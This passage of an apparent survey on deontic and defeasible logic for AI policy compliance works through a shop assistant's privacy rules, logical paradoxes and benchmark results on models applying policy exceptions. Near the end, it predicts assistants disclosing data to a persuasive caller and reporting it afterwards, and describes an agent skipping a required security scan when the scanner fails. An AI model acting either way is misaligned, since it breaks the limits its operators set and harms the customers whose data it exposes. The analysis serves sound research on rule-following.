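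Once the customer has passed the identity check, r2a applies. The rule r3 could block it but requires "hold", which nothing supports, so the customer is cleared. Then r2b applies and conflicts with r1. Nothing ranks r1 above r2b, so the prohibition fails the third condition and the assistant may read out the address.

If the account is also under a fraud hold, r3 applies, and no priority ranks r2a above r3. The procedure can then no longer prove "cleared", so r2b no longer applies and r1 again forbids disclosure.

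When the shop lifts the hold, the facts are the same as in the second case, so the answer is too. But lifting the hold only changes what the assistant may do from then on. If the assistant read out the address while the hold was in place, that is still a breach, so a judge has to apply the procedure to the facts as they stood at the time.

Twice here, adding a fact reversed the answer, which no classical theory allows. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) notes that defeasible rules and defeaters can extend this pattern to exceptions to exceptions, and so on. Neufeld reports that a program can compute all the conclusions in linear time, which makes it practical to check a proposed action before the agent takes it.

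The procedure assumes there is no hold unless one is recorded. This gives an answer where the classical formula gave none, but the answer could be wrong if the fraud team is slow to update its records.

A translator could instead write R3 as a prohibition, "personal and hold ⇒O ¬disclose", and rank it above r2b. All four answers would stay the same. But if the shop later repealed R1, this version would still forbid disclosure during a hold, while the first would not. The first version is more faithful because R3 as written only withdraws a permission.

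The rules so far have not needed the superiority relation, but R10, the rule from the previous section against reading out a full card number, does. As a defeasible rule, R10 is "card ⇒O ¬disclose". If a verified customer asks for the card number, r2b blocks R10 just as it blocks r1, because a defeater counts against every rule for the opposite conclusion. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* explains that proofs use defeaters only to oppose conclusions. The assistant would therefore be free to read out the number until somebody added the ranking R10 > r2b.

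### Which rule prevails

Governatori and colleagues describe three traditional legal principles that can supply such a ranking. Under *lex specialis*, the rule for narrower circumstances prevails over the more general one. Under *lex posterior*, the later rule prevails. Under *lex superior*, the rule from the higher authority prevails, as federal law does over state law. A legislator can also state which rule prevails.

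Of these, specificity is the most tempting to a reader who has only the text, but it applies less often than it seems to. R2 is more specific than R1, because R1 covers all disclosures and R2 covers only those to verified customers. Strictly speaking, neither R2 nor R10 is more specific than the other. R10 covers only card numbers, which are one kind of personal data, but it also applies to callers who haven't passed the identity check, whom R2 doesn't cover.

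The principles can also conflict. Suppose the shop adopted R10 last year and this year adds "verified customers may have anything we hold on them". The new rule, which permits disclosing the card number, takes priority because it is later, but R10, which prohibits disclosing it, is arguably more specific. Applying both principles would rank each rule above the other. The superiority relation can't be circular, so somebody has to rank the principles too.

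Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with Charlie, an immigrant in Italy who applies to join the army under Law 91 of 1992. The army rejects him under Article 51 of the constitution, which comes from a higher authority. His lawyer replies that Law 91 prevails because it specifically covers foreigners who enlist to obtain citizenship. The two sides agree on the facts and on what both norms mean, and disagree only about which norm takes priority.

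Applying a ranking takes little computation, but finding one that produces a desired result can take a lot. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether changing only the ranking can reverse a conclusion is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

A language model given only the text of a policy may lack the information needed to apply two of the principles. R1 to R9 have no dates and don't name the authority behind each rule. A model could also easily mistake their numbering for a ranking, so the shop should state the order if it matters.

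### When nothing ranks the rules

R1 and R9 conflict when a regulator asks for a customer's address, and none of the principles resolves the conflict. Neither rule is more specific, because some requests from regulators involve no personal data and most disclosures do not involve regulators. One could argue that R9 has higher authority because it is backed by law, but R1 may be too, if it implements a data-protection statute.

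In its simplest form, R9 becomes "request ⇒O disclose", which directly opposes r1. A sceptical reasoner accepts only conclusions that survive the conflict. The procedure above is sceptical, so it derives neither the duty to disclose nor the prohibition. A credulous reasoner follows each side separately and builds consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions. One extension contains the duty to disclose and another contains the prohibition. A credulous conclusion needs to appear in at least one extension.

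If a sceptical model treats an act as permitted whenever the procedure can't prove it forbidden, then disclosing the address and withholding it are both permitted. Governatori and Mullins consider three views of such a case: both acts are permitted, neither is, or the rules leave a gap. They favour the first for legal reasoning. They assume that a legal system is consistent and has ways to resolve its conflicts, which rules out the second. A judge also generally can't refuse to decide, and may need to know whether the act was permitted in order to apply another rule.

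That argument suits a court better than a shop, because a judge has the authority to settle the conflict and the assistant doesn't. Nobody can undo a disclosure either, so a cautious designer would have a sceptical assistant withhold the address for now and ask a person which rule prevails. That instruction has to come from outside the logic, because the sceptical result gives no reason to withhold the address rather than disclose it.

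A credulous model would choose one extension and act on it consistently. If it followed R9, it would give the regulator the address and would not have to notify the privacy officer, because the disclosure would not count as a breach. If it followed R1, it would refuse. Piazza and Sabatini argue that reasoning with norms has to be credulous, because a sceptical reasoner discards viable obligations too early. Here, a sceptical assistant would recognise no duty to the regulator at all. However, a credulous model's choice of extension is arbitrary, so two copies of the same assistant could give the regulator opposite answers and each cite a rule in support.

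A third result is possible if the translator sticks closer to the wording. R9 requires a full answer, and doesn't mention addresses. If "answer" and "disclose" are separate propositions, the rules clash only because a full answer would involve disclosure. On Governatori and Mullins' account, both obligations are then in force, at least at first sight. The conflict appears only when a further defeasible rule extends an obligation to whatever the obligatory act implies:

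OX ∧ (X → Y) ⇒ OY

This is a weakened form of inheritance, the principle behind Ross's paradox, and a more specific rule can defeat it. For example, if one law forbids camping at any time and another permits camping on Tuesdays, the general ban doesn't imply a ban on Tuesdays.

Courts sometimes treat both obligations as binding. Governatori and Mullins cite a case in which a company planned to use two ships to carry out two contracts. One ship sank, so the company could perform only one contract, but the court still held it in breach of the other and ordered it to pay damages. If the shop's two duties are both binding, every action the assistant could take violates at least one of them, so the set of allowed actions is empty.

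Depending on the reading, the assistant may do either thing, must follow whichever rule it picked, or has no correct option. Anyone who puts such a case in a test has to decide which answer to mark as correct. The shop can remove the problem by stating whether R9 or R1 prevails.

### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., June 2026) tests how well models handle exceptions in written policies. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot in ten areas, such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. The model being tested reads a policy and a conversation, then must list every rule the chatbot violated.

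The three policies correspond to three levels, L0 to L2. At L0, a model can judge each rule independently. About half the rules are distractors, meaning they concern the conversation's topic but nothing in the conversation triggers them. L1 keeps all the L0 rules and adds exceptions, which waive another rule, and conditional rules, which make another rule stricter in certain circumstances. L2 rewrites the policy around an invented regulatory framework, so a model has to learn new terms. In one such framework, a conversation enters "Contested Standing" when the user claims an exemption that nobody has verified.

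The table shows how often models found the exact set of violated rules. In the rows marked "rule by rule", the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for it, and a program combined the verdicts.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
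| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a harsh measure because an error on one rule fails the whole case. At L1, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the reference answer on 15.3% of the rules that either one listed as violated.

One of the privacy conversations shows how the exceptions work. A startup founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. Rule 12 forbids the chatbot to offer anonymisation methods as a way around consent. Rule 19 waives rule 12 if the conversation has named a strict privacy law, provided the chatbot warns that anonymisation may not replace consent. The chatbot gives that warning, so it violates neither rule. Rule 17 forbids it to outline how to collect the recordings automatically. Rule 18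 waives rule 17 if the conversation mentions children's data, but then requires the chatbot to describe a way of verifying parental consent. The chatbot doesn't, so it violates rule 18 instead of rule 17. Unlike the shop's R2, these exceptions impose requirements of their own, so they can be violated.

Among the GPT-5.5 exception errors that Zhang and colleagues sampled, the most common cause (43%) was applying an exception whose conditions the conversation did not meet. Rule 22 of the same privacy policy could lead to this error. It waives a ban on supplying storage code if the user both reports that a senior engineer has ordered the practice and quotes an authorisation number. The user mentions the lead engineer but gives no number. A model that overlooked the missing number could clear the chatbot of a real violation and wrongly accuse it of breaking rule 22.

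More reasoning helped most where the rules depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a score that allows for a few wrong rules. Higher effort made little difference at L0, but it added 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2. Running a model inside a coding agent, which lets it work through the policy in steps, also helped. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7's exact-match score at L1 rose from 33.3% to 41.1%.

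### How much of the drop is due to exceptions

The policies grow from an average of 16.1 rules at L0 to 28.7 at L1, so exceptions may not explain all of the fall between the two levels. More rules mean more chances to make a mistake, even if no single rule is harder.

By a rough calculation, the number of rules alone could explain GPT-5.5's entire drop. If its errors on different rules were independent, a score of 54.0% on 16.1 rules would mean that it judged each rule correctly about 96.2% of the time. The same accuracy over 28.7 rules would give an exact match in about 33% of cases, close to the 35.3% it scored. The same calculation predicts 38% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for Grok-4.3, well above what they scored, so the number of rules doesn't fully explain their drops. It also doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result on L2, where the model scored 12.9% against a predicted 28%.

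Real errors aren't independent, and there is also evidence that exceptions are difficult in themselves. Exceptions make up about a fifth of the rules at L1, yet they were the largest source of errors for most models. A fairer comparison would add a dozen unrelated rules, but no exceptions, to each L0 policy and measure how far the scores fell.

The rule-by-rule results suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding which rules affect each other. Judging one rule at a time improved performance at L1 by 16 points for GPT-5.5 and 40 for the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. GPT-5.5 even did better at L1 than at L0 in this setting, despite the additional rules. The model sees the relevant exceptions alongside the rule it is judging, unlike in the flat-list reading that failed in the shop. However, somebody has to match the exceptions to the rules first, and the method takes about 29 judgements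 per conversation instead of one.

The reference answers are also open to doubt. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided whether the chatbot had violated each rule. Experts then reviewed a random sample, agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, and removed the cases they disputed. Cases outside the sample kept the models' labels. Even a small share of wrong labels can greatly lower exact-match scores. If 1% of the labels at L1 were wrong, a perfect model would match the full set in only about 75% of cases.

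Some labels look debatable. In the privacy conversation, rule 20 requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's claim of authority needs independent legal verification. The chatbot says "authority claims like that need verification" and recommends consulting a professional, but the reference answer still lists rule 20 as violated, presumably because the warning wasn't explicit enough. A careful human could easily disagree, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task.

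### Too many exceptions or too few

In other studies, models make the opposite error and refuse to apply valid exceptions. Simpson and colleagues tested models on an invented law about spacecraft crews. Under the law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. It failed each of the other seven in all ten repeat attempts. It tended to treat the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age, so it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours.

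When Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%. They work for a company that is deploying a rule engine as the alternative, and they present the unannounced change as a reason not to rely on a model's past accuracy. Their point is reasonable, although the change here was an improvement.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) tested how models handle exceptions from professional practice. Models rarely made mistakes, failing to apply a valid exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and applying an invalid one in 1.3%.

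Whether models wrongly apply exceptions or miss them probably depends more on the test than on any general tendency in the models. *SafePyramid* contains many exceptions that seem to fit the conversation but have one unmet condition, which makes them easy to apply wrongly. The spacecraft cases depend on exemptions that do apply, so the natural mistake is to miss them. Instructions can also change which error a model makes. When Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. A test with only one kind of case would have shown only one of these changes in errors.

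Priorities have received less attention than exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 96 scenarios, each requiring five rules from a pool of 200. Models correctly applied rules containing exceptions 34.6% of the time, the lowest figure for any type of rule, though the highest was only 42.7%. Questions about which rule takes priority had the lowest average score of the seven question types, 28.4 out of 100, but that average rests on few examples because the 96 scenarios were spread over all seven types. Failing to find a rule among the 200 also counted as failing to apply it. Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and set another to low, so the scores probably understate what the models can do when they reason at length.

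## Duties that arise after a rule has been broken

Contrary-to-duty obligations such as R4 and R5 matter because people and programs often break rules, and someone still has to decide what happens next. Van der Torre and Tan (2013) point out in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* that parties to an electronic contract usually treat a violation as a disruption to repair rather than the end of the contract.

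Standard deontic logic defines obligations only by what holds in ideal worlds, where nobody has broken a rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this makes it hard to represent duties that arise after a rule has been broken.

### Chisholm's paradox

In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that. To match this example, the shop needs one more rule, so suppose the privacy officer, tired of false alarms, forbids breach notices when there has been no breach. Suppose also that a caller has not passed the identity check, so any disclosure breaks R1. Let d stand for "the assistant discloses the data" and n for "the assistant sends a breach notice".

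1. O¬d  (there ought to be no disclosure)
2. O(¬d → ¬n)  (it ought to be that if there is no disclosure, there is no notice)
3. d → On  (if there is a disclosure, there ought to be a notice)
4. d  (there is a disclosure)

In ordinary English, the four sentences are compatible and none of them repeats another. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

O¬n  (from 1 and 2, by axiom K)

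On  (from 3 and 4)

¬O¬n  (from On, by axiom D)

The assistant therefore ought to send the notice and ought not to send it. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that the assistant ought to publish the customer's address.

The second sentence puts the whole conditional inside O, while the third puts only the consequent inside. A translator could choose either form for each sentence, which gives four combinations. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) checked all four by computer. The table restates the results for the shop.

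| Second sentence | Third sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬n) | d → On | Contradiction |
| O(¬d → ¬n) | O(d → n) | The third sentence follows from the first |
| ¬d → O¬n | d → On | The second sentence follows from the fourth |
| ¬d → O¬n | O(d → n) | Both of these redundancies |

A redundant sentence means that the translation has lost the rule's content. In the second row, no ideal world contains a disclosure, so "if there is a disclosure, there is a notice" has no counterexample and is true in all of them. "If there is a disclosure, the assistant publishes the address" is true for the same reason, and the shop could repeal R4 without changing anything. In the third row, ¬d → O¬n is true only because there was a disclosure, which also makes ¬d → On true.

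Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, got matching results from a different theorem prover, using the example of a thief who ought to be punished. They prefer the translation in the third row because it at least produces the duty to punish. But under that translation, the thief is punished in every ideal world even though he stole nothing in any of them.

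Prakken and Sergot call this the pragmatic oddity. In their example, someone who breaks a promise owes an apology, so in the ideal worlds the person keeps the promise and also apologises for breaking it. At the shop, the ideal assistant would keep the address private and also report itself for disclosing it.

### Gentle murder

James Forrester found a shorter paradox in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. With k for the murder and g for a gentle murder:

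O¬k,  k → Og,  k

Smith murders Jones, so he ought to murder him gently (Og). A gentle murder is a murder, so by inheritance Og implies that Smith ought to murder Jones (Ok), which contradicts the first premise.

The shop's nine rules contain this paradox even without the privacy officer's addition. R4 creates a duty to report a disclosure. As in the Good Samaritan paradox, inheritance turns that duty into a duty to disclose, which R1 forbids.

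Dates could separate the two duties in R4, since the duty to keep quiet applied before the disclosure and the duty to notify began afterwards. Prakken and Sergot argue that dates can't separate the gentle murderer's duties, because he breaks one at the very moment he fulfils the other. Treating conditions as states and duties as acts doesn't help either. In the murder case both are acts, and in another of their examples both are states: a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A shop rule such as "if you do disclose data to a stranger, leave out the card number" would raise the same difficulty.

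### Ranking worlds from best to worst

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they alter, such as the operator O or the conditional, or by what they add, such as agents or time. Dyadic deontic logic alters the conditional. It uses O(B/A) to mean "B is obligatory given A", and ranks worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. O(B/A) is true if B holds in all the best worlds in which A holds.

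One ranking that suits the shop has four levels:

1. no disclosure and no notice
2. no disclosure, but a needless notice
3. a disclosure and a notice
4. a disclosure and no notice

The best worlds overall contain no disclosure, so O¬d is true. The best worlds without a disclosure contain no notice, so O(¬n/¬d) is true. The best worlds with a disclosure contain a notice, so O(n/d) is true. All three are compatible with the assistant having disclosed the data, and none follows from the rest.

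The drawback is that O(n/d) and d do not together imply On, because On would mean that the best worlds overall contain a notice, and they don't. In *Contrary-to-duty Obligations*, Repplinger distinguishes two tempting inferences. Factual detachment goes from "p, and if p then q is obligatory" to "q is obligatory". Deontic detachment goes from "p is obligatory, and it is obligatory that if p then q" to "q is obligatory". Accepting both brings back Chisholm's contradiction.

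After a breach, an assistant can decide what to do by asking what is obligatory given everything that has happened. This correctly yields the notice, but it also hides the breach. All the best worlds with a disclosure contain a disclosure, so disclosure counts as obligatory given disclosure (O(d/d) is true), and R1 no longer seems to apply. A judge therefore has to evaluate R1 without assuming the disclosure, but evaluate R4 assuming it.

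Rankings also handle exceptions badly. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty, who raised this objection. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. If the best worlds contain no eating with fingers, and the best asparagus worlds do, then the best worlds contain no asparagus, so the exception leads to a prohibition on asparagus. Similarly, a rule requiring the shop's assistant to give verified customers their address on request would, together with R1, imply that verified customers ought not to ask.

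### Ideal duties and actual duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separating two kinds of duty that are both expressed by the word "ought". An ideal duty concerns what was originally possible for the agent, and an actual duty concerns what is still possible now. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) summarise the motivation in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* by saying that violating obligations does not make them vanish.

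The shop's assistant could have kept quiet, so it had an ideal duty not to disclose, which it violated. Nobody can undo the disclosure, so its actual duty is to notify. The two conclusions use different operators, so they don't contradict each other. Someone still has to decide which facts count as settled. An owner can take down a fence, for example, so the actual duty may still be to remove it rather than just paint it white.

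Carmo and Jones revised their system several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proves that the latest version still has a serious fault. The original argument uses exam grades, but it works equally well for four outcomes at the shop:

- **A:** no disclosure
- **B:** a disclosure, with the notice on time
- **C:** a disclosure, with the notice late and access suspended
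- **D:** a disclosure, with the notice late and access not suspended

The derivation below starts from two assumptions that seem safe: given A or B, it ought to be A, and given C or D, it ought to be C.

1. In any context, only the part of an obligation that lies inside the context matters. So given A or B, it ought to be "A or C", and given C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
2. Whatever is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in the two combined. So given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
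3. An obligation survives when the context narrows, as long as someone can still fulfil it. So given B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. A is no longer possible in that context, so by the principle in step 1, it ought to be C.

The assistant has disclosed the data and now has a duty to send the notice late. Kjos-Hanssen calls this a limited form of deontic explosion, because a mediocre outcome becomes obligatory while a better one is still available. The third step looks like the weak point. "A or C" was obligatory in the wide context mainly because of A, and the axiom keeps it obligatory after A is no longer possible.

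The strongest version of the 1997 system is even more restrictive. Kjos-Hanssen proves that its finite models come in only three types. The first has no obligations, the second requires only things already true in the context, and the third has a single forbidden world. R1 fits none of these types because it has to rule out two different worlds, one where disclosure comes with a notice and one where it doesn't. The mathematical claims are verified in the proof-checking language Lean, so any dispute must be about whether the axioms are good.

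Libal and Pascucci (2019), in *Automated reasoning in normative detachment structures with ideal conditions*, avoid the pragmatic oddity by translating the first sentence of Chisholm's set as "in ideal circumstances, it ought to be that she helps". The sentence then describes a duty that holds in ideal worlds, and no longer implies that this duty holds alongside the actual duty to stay silent. They apply the method to a United Nations convention on international sales, where a buyer or seller wants to know what follows from a breach. The method requires someone to read the text first and decide which duties are ideal.

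In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo combine two obligations into a single obligation to do both only if neither depends on a violation of the other. R4's duty to give notice depends on a violation of R1, so the two don't combine into an absurd duty to both keep quiet and report the disclosure.

### Pairs of norms and chains of repair

Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement. It doesn't use possible worlds, but Chisholm's problem still arises in another form. The shop's three norms are (⊤, ¬d), (¬d, ¬n) and (d, n), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Given the input d, the third norm outputs n. In versions of the logic that reuse obligations as inputs, the first norm outputs ¬d, which triggers the second, so the output contains both n and ¬n.

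Makinson and van der Torre's constrained version removes no more norms than it must to make the output consistent with the facts. Here it removes only the first norm, because ¬d contradicts what happened. The other two output n, so the assistant must notify. This result is correct guidance about the next step, but it omits R1. A judge also needs the full list of norms to see which ones the facts contradict.

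A compensation chain keeps the original duty and its repairs together. For R1, R4 and R5 it looks like this:

¬d ⊗ n ⊗ s

Here s stands for suspending access, and ⊗ can be read as "or else". Not disclosing is obligatory. If disclosure happens anyway, notifying becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. If notification doesn't happen either, suspending access becomes the obligatory compensation.

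| What happened | Rules broken | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | None | Compliant |
| Disclosure, notice on time | R1 | Broken but compensated |
| Disclosure, notice late, access suspended | R1, R4 | Broken but compensated |
| Disclosure, notice late, access not suspended | R1, R4, R5 | Broken and not compensated |

A rule-following model could give all three columns as its answer, which would be more useful to a manager than a plain "violation". The chain assumes that each step makes up for breaking the one before. R4 requires a notice but doesn't describe it as compensation, and the customer whose address went to a stranger may not feel compensated by an email to the privacy officer. A chain also has a single order, so if the shop wanted both a notice and an apology, it would have to combine them into one link, and an assistant that did only one would get no credit.

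### Exceptions remove the violation, and repairs leave it standing

Van der Torre and Tan use a fuller version of the cottage rules. There should be no fence. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence. If there is a fence, it should be white. An inspector finds a white fence and has to decide whether the owner has broken the rules.

If there is a cliff, it cancels the ban, and the owner has done nothing wrong. If there isn't, the owner has followed the rule about colour but has still broken the ban and owes the penalty. Van der Torre and Tan describe the ban in this second case as overshadowed but not cancelled. As a working principle, they treat an act against a rule's text as a violation unless a more specific rule overrides it, so that offenders have little opportunity to pass off an offence as an exception.

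The shop has the same pair of cases, and only the caller's status distinguishes them. Suppose the log shows that the assistant read out an address and then notified the privacy officer. If the caller was a verified customer with no fraud hold, R2 removed the prohibition and the notice was unnecessary. If the caller was a stranger, the assistant broke R1 and was then right to send the notice.

A translator can lose this distinction by assuming that a more specific rule overrides a more general one. Suppose R4 becomes "given a disclosure, it ought to be a disclosure with a notice", or O(d ∧ n/d), in the style of the gentle murder example. R4 conflicts with R1 and takes precedence because it applies only when there is a disclosure, while R1 applies in every situation. R1 then stops applying in exactly the cases where somebody breaks it. Disclosing and notifying becomes allowed, so the assistant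 may read any customer's orders to any caller as long as it emails the privacy officer afterwards.

In *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996), Prakken and Sergot argue that contrary-to-duty reasoning is not a kind of defeasible reasoning, and that methods built for exceptions can't distinguish a defeated duty from a violated one.

Parent's 2026 semantics tries to do both jobs with one formal test. One obligation overrides another only if it meets three conditions:

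1. Nobody can meet both requirements, given the background facts.
2. The overriding obligation has the more specific condition.
3. The condition of the overriding obligation is compatible with obeying the other obligation.

The third condition, which Parent takes from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre, stops R4 from permitting disclosure. R4 doesn't override R1, because nobody can obey R1 while disclosing the data. A rule that verified customers must receive their address on request meets the condition, because an assistant could obey R1 by refusing the request.

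As Parent defines it, though, the third condition uses only propositional logic and ignores background facts, and this matters for constitutive rules. Suppose the shop required a notice "after reading out order history". Order history is personal data under R6, so reading it out to a stranger breaks R1. But R6 is a background fact, and without it "order history read out" and "no personal data disclosed" look compatible. The test would then treat the new duty as an exception to R1. A translator could prevent this by replacing "order history" with "personal data" before applying the test.

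The semantics also ranks worlds by how good they are and by how normal they are. A world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in it is also violated in the other, and an obligation doesn't count as violated where an overriding one applies. To judge whether something is obligatory, one compares only the most normal worlds. Because asparagus is unusual, the general ban on eating with fingers survives, and asparagus itself doesn't become forbidden.

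Parent's guarantee that an overridden duty survives depends on whoever writes the rules declaring the exceptional circumstances abnormal. It is easy to call being served asparagus abnormal, but awkward to say the same of verified customers asking for their own address, since a shop probably gets such requests all day.

### Two ways of programming the paradoxes

Answer set programming is a way of writing rules so that a solver can search for consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. Two groups have applied it to these paradoxes but treat the violated duty differently.

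Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, write norms as weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. The solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest penalty. For a contrary-to-duty obligation, an answer set receives a penalty if the agent has not done what the first duty required and the set does not include the second duty.

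They warn against writing such a duty as an exception. The cottage rules do not mean "There may be a fence if it is white", because a white fence is still undesirable, though better than a fence of another color. Their own encoding only partly preserves the first duty. Its core rules exclude any answer set in which someone does a forbidden act, so once the fence exists, the ban cannot be among the conclusions, and the breach appears only as a penalty that the solver could not avoid.

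Hatschka and colleagues had to add the exception for cottages by the sea to their rule about colour as well as to the ban on fences. Otherwise an owner by the sea, whose fence is legal, would still have to paint it white. R4 avoids this problem because it applies after a disclosure "in breach of these rules". If the shop had written "after any disclosure", the assistant would have to notify the privacy officer each time it helped a verified customer.

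Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write an obligation as a constraint that the program drops once somebody has violated it. They regard this as close to what a person would do. For Chisholm's example, the program finds one acceptable outcome, in which the man stays home and doesn't say he is coming. That is good advice, but the answer doesn't record that he ought to have gone.

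Gupta and colleagues use the same device for the asparagus example. Being served asparagus switches off the rule against eating with fingers, just as staying at home switches off the duty to help. This may be enough for an agent that only needs to choose its next action, but it isn't enough for a judge, because the program treats a person who breaks a rule the same as one who falls under an exception. Parent notes that critics made the same objection to some early non-monotonic solutions. They argued that if we can no longer infer that there should be no fence, it is unclear how to represent the violation.

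### Contrary-to-duty obligations in the EU AI Act

Real legislation contains these structures in less tidy forms. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) catalogues the kinds of norm in the Act. High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements. If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not meet them, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

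Lawniczak puts this in Chisholm's form, including the sentence that if the system complies, the provider "must not" take corrective action. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be the better reading. It surely is here, as nobody would want to forbid a cautious recall. The choice also affects the paradox, because the contradiction depends on the "must not" sentence, the second in Chisholm's set, whereas "need not" only permits the provider to do nothing. Forrester's version doesn't depend on such a sentence, so the "need not" reading doesn't remove the problem entirely.

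The duty in Article 20 also depends on what the provider believes. A provider must act if it has good reason to suspect a fault, even if the system turns out to be fine, but it has no duty to act on a fault it has no reason to suspect. So the duty usually follows a violation but doesn't require one.

Under Article 36, one party's breach creates a duty for another. Notified bodies are the organisations that assess whether high-risk systems conform to the Act. If one of them fails to meet its obligations, the public authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. A logic with a single O cannot express this, because "it ought to be that someone withdraws the designation" does not specify who must do it.

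R5 raises the same question. The shop's assistant may have no power to suspend an account, and the rule doesn't name anyone who does. If the assistant sends its notice late, a judge needs to know whether to blame the assistant or the security team for the account staying open.

The same article covers a notified body that "no longer" meets the requirements. Lawniczak observes that the Act strictly requires only that a body meet them before its designation. On that reading, a body that later falls short has not violated this duty, so the authority's duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional duty, not a contrary-to-duty one. The classification can therefore depend on how one reads the timing of a requirement in a different article.

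In experiments with a proof assistant, Carmo and Jones's logic represented selected examples from the Act without difficulty. Adding agents was harder. The more flexible of two extensions, which allows duties for particular groups of agents, had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. Representing duties that pass from one party to another requires both ag
-specific duties and contrary-to-duty obligations.

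### Four errors to expect from models

Each way in which the formal systems fail suggests a mistake that a language model might make with R1 and R4.

| Predicted error | What goes wrong in the logic | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping once in breach | The rules become contradictory and give no usable guidance | After reading an address to a stranger, the assistant carries on and notifies nobody |
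| Treating the repair as permission | The more specific rule overrides the original duty | The assistant decides to help a persuasive stranger and report it afterwards |
| Forgetting the original duty | The violated rule drops out of the result | The notice goes out on time, and a judge reports that nobody broke a rule |
| Repairing when nothing was broken | The repair depends on the act and not on the breach | The assistant reports a disclosure to a verified customer |

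These are predictions. No published test appears to isolate any of the four in language models, and success on related tasks provides little evidence about them.

Farjami and colleagues come closest to this subject. They had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate arguments into several logics, including Carmo and Jones's, and checked the results with a theorem prover. On 103 problems, GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, producing a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases. But the problems cover areas such as bioethics, default reasoning and modal words, and the description of the set doesn't single out duties triggered by violations. If many problems had involved such duties, GPT-4o would probably not have done best with standard deontic logic, which can't represent them properly.

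*DeonticBench*, the large collection of tasks from American rules, is limited in a different way, because an overall score doesn't show whether a model failed on a repair duty or on something else. This limitation applies to the result Dou and colleagues report, that more reasoning effort didn't consistently improve scores.

A related risk arises when agents recover from technical failures. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and check an authorisation before uploading a report. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may find another scanner, or may upload the file without an equivalent check. Both routes complete the task, but only the first meets the original requirement. The scanner's failure doesn't break a rule, so this isn't contrary-to-duty reasoning, but it does suggest that an agent could overlook a standing duty while concentrating on a recovery.

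The first error may be uncommon in strong models, because ordinary writing is full of advice about owning up to mistakes and reporting data breaches. Treating the repair as permission to break the rule seems more likely, particularly when a caller has a sympathetic story and the rules appear to allow helping as long as the repair follows. This error would also be easy to miss, because an assistant that discloses by accident and then notifies can leave the same trace as one that planned to do both, and a test that checks only whether the notice was sent would pass them both.

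## Deadlines, standing duties and compliance checking over time

Checking compliance with R7 or R4 means looking at a stretch of the trace rather than a single moment. R7 requires the assistant to keep the session recorded throughout, and a recording that is running when the call ends could have been off earlier. R4 requires the assistant to notify the privacy officer within 24 hours after an improper disclosure, and nobody can tell at the moment of disclosure whether it will.

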